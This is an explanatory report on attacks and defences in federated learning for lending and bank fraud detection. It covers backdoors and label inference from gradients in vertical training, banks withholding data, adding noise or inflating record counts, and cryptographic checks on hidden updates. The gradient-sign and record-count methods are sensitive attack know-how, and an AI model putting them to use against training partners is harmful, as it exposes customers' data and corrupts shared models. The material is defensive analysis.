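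Zhao and colleagues also tested a simple check for manipulated embeddings, which compares the largest number in each embedding with the range seen in training. It separated manipulated embeddings from normal ones almost perfectly when an attack was effective, but did only slightly better than guessing when the attack mostly failed. The check also works on live applications because it doesn't require the true outcome. He and Chang's attack was not among the nine tested, and it might pass a check based on size because it shrinks its special embedding to the average size of the normal ones. The check would certainly miss a phone company that falsely reports no late bills.

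### How well the defences worked

BVBench also measures how a defence affects the model's answers. Stopping the model from giving the attacker's chosen answer is of little use if the lender gets a different wrong answer. The table shows selected defences on the two datasets where attacks were strongest, with attack success and F1 scores averaged over all nine attacks.

| Defence | NUSWIDE: normal F1 | Attack success | F1 on attacked cases | Vehicle: normal F1 | Attack success | F1 on attacked cases |
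|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 82.8% | 49.4 | 83.7 | 73.7% | 35.7 |
| VFLIP | 41.9 | 50.0% | 41.9 | 22.4 | 33.6% | 21.3 |
| VFLMonitor | 76.7 | 60.1% | 73.2 | 62.5 | 29.0% | 31.8 |
| Noise in gradients | 75.9 | 54.4% | 71.6 | 82.7 | 57.2% | 53.7 |
| Normalised embeddings | 76.7 | 54.0% | 68.3 | 84.7 | 73.8% | 42.5 |

VFLIP tries to identify and repair suspicious embeddings. On NUSWIDE it reduced attack success to exactly 50%, the level of a useless attack, but the model's F1 score was the same with and without an attack and far below normal. The model was probably giving everyone the same answer. VFLMonitor compares the most likely answers according to each party's data. It did well on NUSWIDE but lowered the normal score by more than 20 points on the vehicle data.

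The two simpler defences look more promising for lenders. One adds random noise to the gradients that suppliers receive, and the other, normalisation, rescales every embedding to a common size. On NUSWIDE, both brought attack success close to the 50% floor and restored most correct answers, but lowered accuracy in normal use by about two percentage points. On the vehicle data, noise helped only partly and normalisation didn't reduce attack success. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no defence works reliably across datasets. A lender would have to test a defence on its own model before relying on it.

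VFLIP, VFLMonitor and the other defences for vertical training also need embeddings that the lender knows to be clean, which it can't easily get from a supplier it doesn't trust. But the lender eventually learns who repaid. If applicants with an unusually favourable embedding from one supplier default more often than the model predicted, something is wrong with that supplier's data or with the model. This check would also catch plain false reporting, but only months later and only if there are enough such loans for the pattern to stand out.

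### Would a supplier know what the model predicts?

Zhao and colleagues' strongest argument is that the attacker wouldn't know enough to start. All nine attacks need some information about the outcomes, such as a few records known to belong to the target class, but the active party doesn't have to reveal what it is predicting or how many classes there are. Without such information, they say, none of the existing attacks is feasible.

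This is a good criticism of attacks that assume hundreds of known outcomes, but it seems too strict as a description of lending. Liu, Lou and colleagues take the opposite view, that the parties work toward a shared training objective and typically exchange a few examples beforehand. Neither group offers evidence from real contracts. But the contracts that practitioners described to Kuo and colleagues cover who may use the model, and it would be odd to negotiate that without mentioning credit.

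Data-protection law makes secrecy even harder. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. A phone company has to know that its billing records will be used for credit scoring before it can judge whether that use is compatible with the purposes it collected them for. A lender therefore probably couldn't hide the purpose, though it could keep its exact definition of default secret.

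It is harder to find out which customers defaulted than what the model is for, but He and Chang's attack needs this information for only one person, and they point out that the firms have customers in common who could be paid to help. An employee of the phone company who has borrowed from the lender already knows one outcome. So a realistic attacker in credit knows the model's purpose and can find out a handful of outcomes. BVBench provides the outcomes its attacks need, so its results show what such an attacker might do, though success depends heavily on how accurate those outcomes are. For one of the stronger attacks on the vehicle data, making the known outcomes 20% less accurate reduced success by more than 25%.

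A participant that doesn't know which applicants defaulted can also rely on common sense about its data. For example, a phone company can guess that late bills count against an applicant.

### Working out who defaulted

A supplier may want to know which of the lender's customers defaulted. That list would be valuable to a phone company that sells handsets on credit, but the customers never agreed to let the company have it. Working out the lender's outcomes, which researchers call label inference, is also the first step in most planned backdoors.

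The returned gradients are the most direct source. In the worked example, the phone company's gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_1} = 1.5\,(p-y)$$

where ℓ is the error. Since p is between 0 and 1, the gradient is positive for everyone who repaid and negative for everyone who defaulted. The borrower above produced 0.75, and would have produced −0.75 by defaulting. The phone company doesn't know the lender's weight of 1.5 and can't be sure which sign means default, but one known outcome settles it. For longer embeddings, the gradients of the two groups point in opposite directions.

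A top model with more layers scrambles this pattern at first. He and Chang explain that it partly returns during training because borrowers with the same outcome come to activate similar parts of the top model. On the income data, their method made no mistakes with top models of one to four layers, but it inferred outcomes for only the one in 16 training records where its confidence was highest. This is enough to prepare a backdoor. *LEA* (2026), which proposes another inference attack, also reports that gradients can reveal the outcome in two-class tasks even when the active party trains its own top model.

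The supplier can also learn about people's outcomes from its own bottom model. If the trained model produces similar embeddings for people with the same outcome, the supplier can use the embeddings to sort people into groups. If the supplier also knows a few of the outcomes, it can add a final layer to the bottom model and train it to predict the rest. Researchers call this model completion.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that this source is weaker than earlier work suggested. They found that the most informative layer of the top model carried 13 to 307 times as much information about the outcome as the most informative layer of the bottom models. In their view, bottom models mostly learn to describe the data, and inference works when the data happen to fall into the same groups as the outcomes, as handwritten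 digits do because images of the same digit look alike.

To test this, Liu, Xu and colleagues gave the same images new labels that matched their appearance less well, such as odd and even for the digits. The full model remained as accurate, but the reported accuracy of sorting embeddings fell from 85.5% to 17.0%. These figures overstate the drop because the results were rescaled. Guessing between two classes is right half the time, but it was scored as 10% to match guessing among ten classes. A perfect attack on odd and even therefore scores only 20%, and a score of 17.0% means that the attacker got about 85% of the answers right. On photographs of house numbers, the attack did fall to the level of guessing.

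For credit, this suggests that the leak depends on the supplier's data. Phone records may not divide neatly into people who repay and people who don't. But the lender chose its suppliers because their data help predict default, so some connection to repayment is likely.

### Moving the split

Liu, Xu and colleagues propose a defence that takes little extra effort. The firms keep the same layers but split the model earlier, so the lender holds more of them and each supplier holds fewer. A bottom model with fewer layers learns less about outcomes. The table shows the share of outcomes that a single supplier inferred correctly when the model was split two layers from the end, and then five.

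| Images | Sorting embeddings, 2 layers | Sorting embeddings, 5 layers | Model completion, 2 layers | Model completion, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| Small photographs (CINIC-10) | 44.3% | 13.8% | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
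| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

Guessing would score about 10% on the first four collections and 2% on the traffic signs. Moving the split sharply reduced the first attack's accuracy on most of the collections, and changed the model's own accuracy by no more than 1.5 points. It was much less effective against model completion, which still let a supplier that knew a few outcomes infer nearly two thirds of the house numbers. Moving the split also strengthened five other defences, including adding noise and clipping gradients.

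A lender should be careful about relying on this result. All five datasets contain images, and Liu, Xu and colleagues tested the new split only against the two attacks that use the bottom model. In separate experiments, they found that the limited information in bottom models made virtually no difference to an attack that reads the outcome from the sign of a gradient. They regard that attack as impractical because it needs gradients tied closely to the final prediction and generally works only with two classes. Predicting loan default meets the second condition, since a borrower either defaults or does not. *LADSG* (2025) proposes protecting gradients and bottom models together, since an attacker can combine what it learns from both.

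Moving the split also shifts some of the risk to the suppliers, because an embedding that has passed through fewer layers keeps more of the original data. The lender might be able to reconstruct a customer's phone records from it. Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend a compromise but leave finding the best one to future work. The lender and its suppliers will probably disagree about which compromise is best.

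### Where lenders use it

Some lenders use vertical training, though accounts of it are brief. The survey *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) reports that WeBank and partner companies completed a joint model with invoice data, and that Ant Group announced a risk-control system that adds outside credit data to a joint model under cryptographic protection. Liu, Lou and colleagues report that WeBank also uses vertical training in risk control for small-business loans. These accounts describe companies' projects but aren't independent evaluations, and they don't establish how many loans depend on the method.

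Joint training of this kind is probably not widespread. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, write that real-world deployment remains limited and that there are few or no workable methods for some common practical situations. One of them works at WeBank, so the judgement comes partly from someone in the business.

The security research also covers only some of the models that lenders might use. The attacks in BVBench target neural networks, but many models for tables of financial data are collections of decision trees. Firms that train trees together don't exchange embeddings and gradients in the same form, so the success rates above may not apply to tree models. A lender using trees would still depend on its suppliers for information about each new applicant, and a supplier could falsify it.

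## Rival banks training a shared fraud detector

Banks that train a fraud detector together compete for the same customers, unlike a lender and the phone company that supplies it with data. Their training is horizontal, as it is among hospitals. A bank in such a group may want a good detector for itself and a slightly worse one for the others, and it can pursue this without sabotaging anything.

### What banks have tried so far

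Swift, the bank-owned cooperative that carries payment messages between financial institutions, has tested joint training with 13 of them. Swift (2025) reports that the joint model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The announcement gives no detection rates, so the improvement could be from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. The trial used ten million artificial transactions, so no bank risked exposing its customers' data or its trade secrets. It is therefore evidence that the method can work among willing participants, but not that competing banks would agree to take part. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions.

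In Turkey, the credit bureau Kredi Kayıt Bürosu (KKB) is coordinating a project with five banks and an AI centre at Koç University. According to Habertürk's *Kredi başvuru sahteciliğini önlemede yapay zeka iş birliği*, the partners will test their approach on real bank data and assess ways to protect privacy during training. The article covers the start of the project, so it has no results. Neither Swift nor Habertürk mentions what would happen if a bank contributed dishonestly.

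The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs much of the country's payment infrastructure, began a fraud-detection pilot with four banks in 2025. *NPCI Launches Pilot AI Model to Detect Fraud* (The New Indian Express, 2025) reports that the banks share findings from their own fraud systems with NPCI, which compares the risk scores. The Free Press Journal describes another NPCI pilot, for a model that traces stolen money between accounts, but doesn't give the number of banks or mention joint training.

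In July 2026, a member of India's parliament asked about an NPCI pilot. The finance ministry's reply, reproduced in TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026), neither confirms nor denies the pilot, but describes a separate platform on which seven banks share data and train models. This platform may be ordinary data pooling, which would at least let the operator inspect what each bank supplies.

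The smallest trial had two banks. BNY's *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Financial Transactions through Decentralized AI* introduces Project AIKYA, a proof of concept with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain business. J.P. Morgan claims the test proved that jointly trained models can outperform individual ones.

In Turkey, in India and in the Swift trial, a shared institution is in charge rather than one of the competing banks. This removes one conflict of interest, but the banks still have reasons to hold back.

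### Why a bank might hold back

A bank's fraud losses depend partly on how its defences compare with those of other banks. According to *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025), when one British institution improves its monitoring or identity checks, criminals move to less secure providers, often smaller banks and payment firms. If every bank used the same excellent detector, total fraud might fall, but the bank that used to have the best detector would lose its advantage.

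This motive has limits, because a fraudulent payment often passes through two banks, and a better detector at the receiving bank can protect the sending bank's customers. Rivals have also cooperated before. In 2004 the British firm Jaywing brought major banks together to share data on application fraud, in which criminals apply for accounts or loans under false pretences.

A bank that wants to keep its lead can withhold its most useful records. If it has just discovered a new kind of scam, it can leave those cases out of the joint training and use them only to improve a private copy of the model. The bank still computes the update it sends correctly from real records, so the coordinator has no way to know that cases are missing.

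Adding random noise to the update has a similar effect to hiding records. Suppose a bank estimates an average from n records, and the variance of its estimate (the expected squared error) is σ²/n. Hiding half the records doubles the variance to 2σ²/n, and so does adding noise with variance σ²/n to the full estimate. The bank could also defend the noise as a way to provide differential privacy.

A free-riding bank wants the model without paying to investigate suspicious payments and label them correctly, so it trains on a few old records or sends back something close to the last round's update. If one of five equally weighted banks sends an update of zero while the others send 1.0, the average is 0.8 instead of 1.0. More rounds of training can make up for the smaller step, but they can't replace the missing information from the fifth bank's records.

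### False record counts

A bank can also send an accurate update but lie about how many records produced it. Suppose the best value of one parameter is 2 for bank A's customers and 5 for the customers of banks B and C. Bank A has 20% of the records and B and C have 40% each, so the weighted average is 4.4. If A claims three times as many records as it has, its weight rises to about 43% and the average falls to 3.7. The joint model then fits A's customers better and its rivals' customers worse.

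A defence that looks for strange updates wouldn't catch this, because the update is genuine. The coordinator could compare each bank's claim with the transaction volumes it reports to its regulator, which would expose a crude exaggeration. A subtler bank could duplicate its records, so the training software really does count three times as many. Transaction totals are also a poor measure of a bank's contribution, since confirmed frauds are rare and much more informative than ordinary payments. Banks may be reluctant to tell even the coordinator how many frauds they have.

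Giving every bank equal weight removes the reason to lie about record counts. But the joint model may be less accurate than one weighted by honest record counts, as it was for skin lesions in Malkani's audit. Capping each bank's weight would be a compromise.

### A game between competitors

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, used game theory to work out what rational competitors would do. In their simplest case, N banks each have the same number of records and want to estimate one average. Each bank sends the coordinator its own estimate, possibly distorted, and receives the mean of all the estimates. If e_i is the expected squared error of bank i's final estimate, its payoff is

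$$R_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}e_j-\lambda_i e_i$$

The first term is the average error of the bank's rivals, which the bank wants to be large. The second is its own error, which it wants to be small. The number λ_i is how much more the bank cares about its own accuracy than about its rivals' inaccuracy.

Let v be the variance of a single bank's honest estimate, and let α_j² be the variance of the noise that bank j adds. If the banks add only random noise and take the coordinator's answer at face value, the error is

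$$e_i=\frac{v}{N}+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_j^2$$

A bank that adds noise to its contribution knows exactly what it added, so it can subtract that noise from the shared result. The noise therefore reduces its rivals' accuracy but not its own. Even a bank that cares a thousand times more about its own accuracy than about reducing its rivals' accuracy still gains a little by adding noise.

Suppose four banks want to estimate how many payments in 10,000 are fraudulent, and each bank working alone has a squared error of 4. If all four are honest, averaging their estimates reduces the error to 4/4 = 1. If one bank adds noise with variance 16 to the estimate it shares, each rival's squared error rises by 16/4² = 1.

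| What the banks send | Error of the bank that adds noise | Error of an honest bank |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | – | 1 |
| One adds noise | 1 | 2 |
| All four add noise | 4 | – |

Every bank faces the same temptation to be dishonest. If all four give in and use the average unadjusted, their errors return to 4, the same as if they had worked alone. Giving equal weight to the shared answer and their own estimate lowers the error to 2.5, which is still much worse than the 1 they would have had by being honest.

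Dorner and colleagues prove that, without a limit on distortion, the banks cannot settle on any finite amount of it. As long as the others use the shared answer at all, a bank does better by distorting its estimate more. In practice, a wildly wrong estimate would attract suspicion. If the banks can add noise only up to some limit, the stable outcome is that they all add the maximum. If that limit is low, working together is still worthwhile.

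### Making honesty the best reply

The proposed remedy is to charge each bank according to how far its estimate m_i lies from the average m̄ of all the estimates. The coordinator then shares each bank's charge equally among the other banks, so bank i's net payment is

$$p_i=C\,\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2-\frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m_j-\bar m\rVert^2$$

where C sets the size of the charge. The coordinator needs only the estimates themselves. It doesn't have to know the true answer or prove that anybody cheated.

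In the four-bank example, a bank that adds noise with variance 16 moves the average by a quarter of the noise, which leaves the bank three quarters of the noise away from it. Its squared distance is (9/16) × 16 = 9 on average, compared with 1 for each honest bank. The honest banks' ordinary sampling errors also create distances, but these cancel out on average. With C = 1/4, the dishonest bank pays a net (9 − 1)/4 = 2. This is more than the 1 it gained by making its rivals' estimates worse, so it would have done better to be honest. Each honest bank receives about 0.67.

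The general condition is

$$C>\frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1}$$

which is 1/8 for four banks. Above that level, honesty is a bank's best reply to honesty from the others. The outcome in which all of them are honest is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no bank can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Dorner and colleagues admit that dishonest equilibria exist as well, but expect banks to find them harder to agree on. Four honest banks would also have reason to take part and not rely on their own data, as long as each gives its own accuracy at least about 44% as much weight as its rivals' errors.

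Training a real model takes many rounds, so the researchers extended the proof to gradient descent, with a charge in every round. This proof covers only added noise, not a deliberate push in one direction, and assumes that each bank decides in advance how much noise to add. It also applies only to models whose error has a single lowest point, which excludes most neural networks.

They therefore tested the charge on a neural network that reads handwriting, using characters from 3,597 people. Three people contributed to each training step. One third of the contributors added noise, which benefited them when there was no charge but not when the charge was large enough. With one such charge, 90% of people would have paid less than 0.006 in total if everyone had been honest, while heavy noise raised the model's error by 0.042 on the same scale. On a collection of Twitter messages, honest people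 would have paid more under an effective charge, up to 0.034 for 90% of them.

The team also replaced the average with a median. The same amount of noise then did less harm, but a participant could do as much damage as before by adding more, and the charge still worked. This supports using robust aggregation and penalties together, since a robust rule limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to cause it.

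### When the banks' customers really differ

The charge depends on knowing how much money a change in accuracy is worth to a bank. In the example, a payment of 1 has to matter to a bank as much as one unit of its rivals' squared error. A bank would have to put a price on a competitor's missed frauds, and the coordinator would have to know roughly what that price was.

Dorner and colleagues offer a version without money, in which the coordinator sends a noisier answer to any bank whose estimate looks suspicious. They later found an error in the proof while using a language model to translate their results into Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. A bank that ignores the shared answer doesn't care how noisy it is, so it could send estimates that were false by any amount. The corrected theorem therefore applies only to banks that make at least some use of the shared answer.

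A more serious problem for banks is that the charge penalizes a bank for having unusual customers as well as for dishonesty. Suppose all four banks report honestly. Three have 10 fraudulent payments in 10,000, and the fourth, which serves many recent immigrants and small online traders, has 18. The average is 12, so the fourth bank is 6 away and the others are 2 away. With C = 1/4, the fourth bank pays a net (36 − 4)/4 = 8, four times what the dishonest bank paid on average in the earlier example. It could avoid the payment by falsely reporting 10.

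The theory allows the banks' true averages to differ, but it assumes the differences are random. Each bank draws its customers from the same range of possibilities and can't predict whether it will be the odd one out, so the payments cancel out over many draws. A real bank knows what kind of customers it has. If it expects to pay every time, it will either stay away or imitate the others, and the consortium will lose the data that would have improved its model most. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that unusual participants may refuse to join. They advise keeping the charge as low as possible and using the scheme only where a common distribution of data is plausible.

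The theory also assumes that every bank wants to know the average across all banks. The bank with 18 frauds in 10,000 mainly wants a detector that works for its own customers, so the honest joint answer of 12 might not be much of a reward for it.

The charge can also fail when few banks take part. With only two, as in Project AIKYA, both are always equally far from their average, so neither makes a net payment and the charge deters nothing. In a group of four, two banks could agree to shift their estimates by the same amount in the same direction. The average would move halfway towards them, leaving all four banks equally far from it, and again nobody would pay. Dorner and colleagues expect the scheme to survive small conspiracies but not ones large enough to move the average, which two banks can do in a consortium of four or five.

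Finally, the charge would not deter an intruder who falsifies a bank's updates, because the bank would have to pay it.

### Paying for what each bank adds

Another approach is to measure how much each bank improves the detector and pay it accordingly. The usual measure is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Imagine the banks joining one at a time, and record how much the detector improves when each one arrives. A bank that joins late may add little because the others have already supplied similar data, so the Shapley value takes the average over every possible order of arrival:

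$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big]$$

Here S is the set of banks that arrived before bank i, and V(S) is the value of a detector trained on their data.

Suppose V is the number of frauds caught out of 100 test cases. Banks A and B are large and see mostly the same kinds of fraud, while bank C is small and sees different ones.

| Banks in the training | Frauds caught |
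|---|---|
| A alone | 40 |
| B alone | 40 |
| C alone | 20 |
| A and B | 50 |
| A and C | 60 |
| B and C | 60 |
| All three | 70 |

Bank A adds 40 if it arrives before B and only 10 if it arrives after. Each happens in half of the orders, so A's Shapley value is 25, and so is B's. Bank C always adds 20. The values sum to 70, the number of frauds the full detector catches. If the detector saved €7 million a year, A and B would each receive €2.5 million and C €2 million.

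This treats bank C much better than charging it for being different would, because it rewards C for knowing something the others don't. It also gives a free rider almost nothing, and a bank whose noise makes the detector worse could get a negative value.

But banks can manipulate it. Suppose A enters a subsidiary as a fourth member and gives it a copy of A's own records. The detector catches no more frauds than before, but at least one of A's two entries now arrives before B in two thirds of the orders. Their combined value therefore rises to 30, and B's falls to 20. A has taken €500,000 from B without contributing any new data. The coordinator could treat a bank and its subsidiaries as one member, although that wouldn't help if two separate banks secretly shared their data.

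Whoever supplies the test cases also influences the payments. If every bank submits some, each has a reason to choose frauds that its own training data help to catch. A test set of past frauds will undervalue a bank that contributes cases of a new scam, because no test case resembles them. The bank may then keep the new cases for itself, which the payments were supposed to prevent.

Even an accurate payment may be too small. If bank C expects to lose €3 million a year because its rivals will catch the frauds that only C used to catch, a payment of €2 million will not persuade it to share.

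The calculation also takes a lot of computing power, because the exact method requires a separate model for every combination of banks. That means seven models for three banks, 31 for the five in the Turkish project and 8,191 for the 13 in Swift's. Approximate methods need fewer models, but the banks could also dispute the approximation. The coordinator also has to evaluate each bank's contribution separately, which is difficult if the banks use secure aggregation.

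The practitioners Kuo and colleagues interviewed rarely use schemes of this kind to divide the benefits. They rely on contracts instead, and their partners tend to be of similar size, so they may gain less from an elaborate scheme. Most of the bank projects are also still trials, and there is little to divide until a joint detector starts saving money.

A simpler rule would require each bank to contribute a minimum number of confirmed frauds, which somebody outside the group would check. A credit bureau such as KKB may be well placed to check fraudulent loan applications, since it probably has its own record of many of them. It could notice invented or duplicated cases, but it would have more trouble noticing that a bank had left out its newest ones, because at first only that bank would know they were frauds.

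## Checking updates that are hidden for privacy

A coordinator needs to see each update separately to compare updates, test them on trusted records or measure what each bank adds. Many institutions would rather not show their updates, because an update can reveal the records behind it. If the coordinator sees only the total, the records are safer, but an attacker is harder to detect. Kuo and colleagues list cryptographic methods as the answer to training with untrusted parties. These methods can check some properties of a hidden update, though several work less well with four to twenty participants than with thousands.

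### What an update reveals

The leak is easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose a hospital predicts heart disease from a weighted sum of a patient's measurements, which the model turns into a probability p. The true outcome y is 1 for disease and 0 otherwise. If the hospital trains on a single patient with measurements x, the gradients for the weights w and for the constant term b are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=(p-y)\,x\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}=p-y$$

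where ℓ is the error. Dividing the first by the second gives x, the patient's complete measurements. If the coordinator receives −42 for age, −150 for cholesterol and −0.6 for the constant, the patient is 70 years old with a cholesterol level of 250. The minus sign also shows that the patient has the disease.

When the hospital trains on many patients at once, the same division gives only a weighted mixture of their measurements, and several steps of local training obscure them further. This offers some protection but doesn't guarantee privacy. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) cite several attacks that reconstruct sensitive training data from gradients.

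A dishonest coordinator can make the leak worse by sending one hospital a model altered to make its update reveal more. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) mentions a defence in which the participants compare short digital fingerprints of the models they received and stop if the fingerprints differ. For six hospitals, this takes only a few messages.

### Three banks and their masks

Secure aggregation hides updates behind random numbers that cancel out. Suppose banks A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 1.2 and −5.2 for one parameter, and C is malicious. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one bank adds to its update and the other subtracts.

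| Bank | True update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +40 (with B), +13 (with C) | 54.0 |
| B | 1.2 | −40 (with A), +25 (with C) | −13.8 |
| C | −5.2 | −13 (with A), −25 (with B) | −43.2 |
| Total | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

The coordinator learns that the total is −3.0, which may look odd, but it can't tell which bank is responsible. It would have received the same three numbers if the updates from A, B and C had been −5.2, 1.0 and 1.2, and their masks had added up to 59.2, −14.8 and −44.4 respectively. For any three updates that total −3.0, there are masks that would produce the same numbers. In real systems, numbers also wrap around after a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, so the size of a masked number reveals nothing about the update.

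*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation keeps updates confidential but can't stop a participant from sending a malformed or hostile one.

Confidentiality is also weaker in a small group. Bank A can subtract its own 1.0 from the total and learn that B and C sent −4.0 between them. If A and B share their updates with each other, they can work out C's exactly. Bell and colleagues say acceptable privacy and accuracy require at least 100 to 10,000 participants, depending on the application. A consortium of five banks is far below that, but a bank's update already combines the records of many customers, while a phone's update usually comes from one person.

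Some defences still work when updates are hidden because they need only the total of several updates. A coordinator can train separate models with different groups of three or more hospitals, using secure aggregation within each group, and let the models vote. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *EIFFeL* that such voting is compatible with hidden updates. But the median, Krum and tests on trusted data need to see each participant's update separately. So does the method of Arazzi and colleagues, in which the coordinator tests every participant's model on each class of example.

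### Proving that an update is small

A participant can prove that its hidden update is not too large. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is usually a limit B on the largest single change or on the overall length of the update:

$$\max_j|\Delta_j|\le B\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\Delta_j^2}\le B$$

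where Δ_j is the change to parameter j.

In RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, each participant first commits to its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because nobody else can see the contents and the sender can't change them later. For one parameter, participant i's commitment is

$$c_i=g^{\Delta_i}h^{r_i}$$

where Δ_i is its update, r_i is its mask, and g and h are public values from a mathematical group in which multiplying is easy but working out an exponent is generally hard. Multiplying the commitments adds up their contents:

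$$\prod_i c_i=g^{\sum_i\Delta_i}\,h^{\sum_i r_i}$$

The protocol tells the coordinator the sum of the masks, so it can remove the masking factor. The total update is small enough that the coordinator can then find it by searching, without seeing any individual update. Each participant attaches a proof that its hidden number is within the limit.

The proof has to account for the clock arithmetic. On a clock that restarts at 100, a change of 10 has a square of 100, which reads as 0, so a very large update could appear to have zero length. RoFL prevents this by requiring a proof that each change is small, as well as a proof about the sum of the squares.

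Suppose the three banks set a limit of 1.5. The worst that C can send is −1.5, which makes the average 0.23 instead of about 1.1. C can still slow the training down but can't reverse it. If the limit is B, one of n equally weighted participants can shift the average by at most 2B/n, by sending −B instead of B. This maximum shift is half the limit with four participants and a tenth of it with twenty.

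A good limit on update length is hard to choose. Lycklama and colleagues found that a loose limit let a backdoor through, while a very tight one slowed training because honest participants had to shrink their updates. They recommend 1.5 times the median of the lengths that participants report, since a few false reports can't move a median far. But an honest hospital with unusual patients may have a long update, and this limit would reduce its influence, as the robust rules can.

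### What the proofs cost

The computing time and data needed for these checks depend mainly on the size of the model. For a model with 262,000 parameters and a limit on how much each could change, Lycklama and colleagues measured 154 seconds of computing per participant in each round. Each participant sent 51 MB, 48 times as much as sending the update openly. The coordinator needed 19 to 20 seconds to check each participant, so it would need about 80 seconds for four participants and six and a half minutes for twenty. Checking only a random sample of the parameters reduced the participant's time to 9 seconds and the coordinator's to 3 seconds per participant, but might miss an attack that changes very few parameters.

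Bell and colleagues' system, ACORN, greatly reduced the amount of data sent by putting a whole update into one short commitment. A laptop took 76 seconds to process an update of about 262,000 parameters and sent 0.84 MB. During training of an image model with 273,000 parameters, a round took a participant 100 seconds with ACORN, compared with 21 seconds for secure aggregation without proofs. ACORN increased the amount of data sent by about 1%.

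*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) saves work in another way, by using a check that has a limited chance of passing an oversized update but almost always passes updates from honest participants.

Arazzi and colleagues consider cryptographic protection too demanding for many cross-silo projects. That seems right for large image models. At RoFL's rate, the proofs for a network with 25 million parameters would take each hospital about four hours per round. But for a credit or clinical model with 1,000 parameters, they would take less than a second, so computing time is a poor reason to leave them out when a consortium trains on tables of payments or patient records.

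The consortium also has to decide what happens when a check fails. RoFL and ACORN-detect, the simpler version of ACORN, can detect a bad contribution but can't remove it and finish the round. An attacker could use this to block training among thousands of phones. This is less of a problem in a consortium, because the coordinator knows whose size proof failed and can restart without that participant. A failed proof would also be useful evidence in a contract dispute. But a participant that uses inconsistent masks can spoil the round without the coordinator knowing who did it.

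ACORN-robust, the other version, identifies such participants and removes their contributions, but needs more exchanges of messages. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), a system developed partly at J.P. Morgan, needs three exchanges for any number of participants, compared with more than six for ACORN-robust. This reduction matters most when the coordinator has to wait for many slow devices, so twenty banks with reliable connections would gain less. Armadillo's tests assume that at most 5% of participants are corrupt, which allows for one corrupt bank in a group of twenty but none in a group of six. Both systems rely on the coordinator to follow the protocol.

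### Letting the other participants check

A size limit is a crude test, but EIFFeL can enforce any public test that can be applied to one update at a time, such as whether the update points in a similar direction to one computed on trusted data. The other participants check each update without seeing it.

EIFFeL uses secret sharing to let participants test updates without seeing them. Suppose a bank wants to hide the number 7. It chooses a random line whose height at zero is 7, such as 7 + 3x, and gives four other banks the heights at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 10, 13, 16 and 19. One bank alone learns nothing about the hidden number, because a line through its point could have any height at zero. Any two banks together can draw the line and find the 7. The participants test each update using their shares and reveal only whether it passed. They then add up their shares of the updates that passed,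 which gives the coordinator the total of those updates.

A malicious checker can report a false height. If one of four heights is wrong, the other three still lie on one line, so the coordinator can identify the error. With only three heights, one of them wrong, each pair gives a different line and nobody can tell which is correct. Handling more malicious checkers requires a more complicated curve and about three checkers for each malicious one. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove a theorem with a slightly stricter limit, which requires the number of malicious participants to be less than (n − 1)/3 rounded down, where n is the number of participants.

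| Participants | Malicious participants the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 |

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even one attacker in the federations of four and six participants that Malkani studied. A consortium that small could use RoFL or ACORN-detect instead, but would have only the limit on update size.

EIFFeL's published measurements cover 50 to 250 participants. With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and 10,000 parameters, each participant needed about 11 seconds and 132 MB per round. The work grows in proportion to the number of participants, the number of malicious ones and the number of parameters, so EIFFeL is better suited to small groups. The table uses this rule to estimate EIFFeL's resource use for 20 participants, five of them malicious, and compares the estimate with measurements of the other two systems. All three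 rows are for about 262,000 parameters, but the measurements were made on different computers.

| System | Computing time per participant | Data per participant |
|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 154 seconds | 51 MB |
| ACORN-detect | 76 seconds | 0.84 MB |
| EIFFeL (estimate) | 29 seconds | 350 MB |

For seven participants, one of them malicious, the same rule gives about 2 seconds and 24 MB. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also reduced the overhead by compressing updates before checking them. This worked well for small models, but compressing 273,000 parameters to 10,000 lowered accuracy by about 7%.

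EIFFeL keeps updates private even from a coordinator that breaks the rules, but it relies on the coordinator to reject bad updates. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a coordinator wants a good model, so it has no reason to accept a bad update. This argument is less convincing when the coordinator is one of several competing banks and could accept a bad update of its own.

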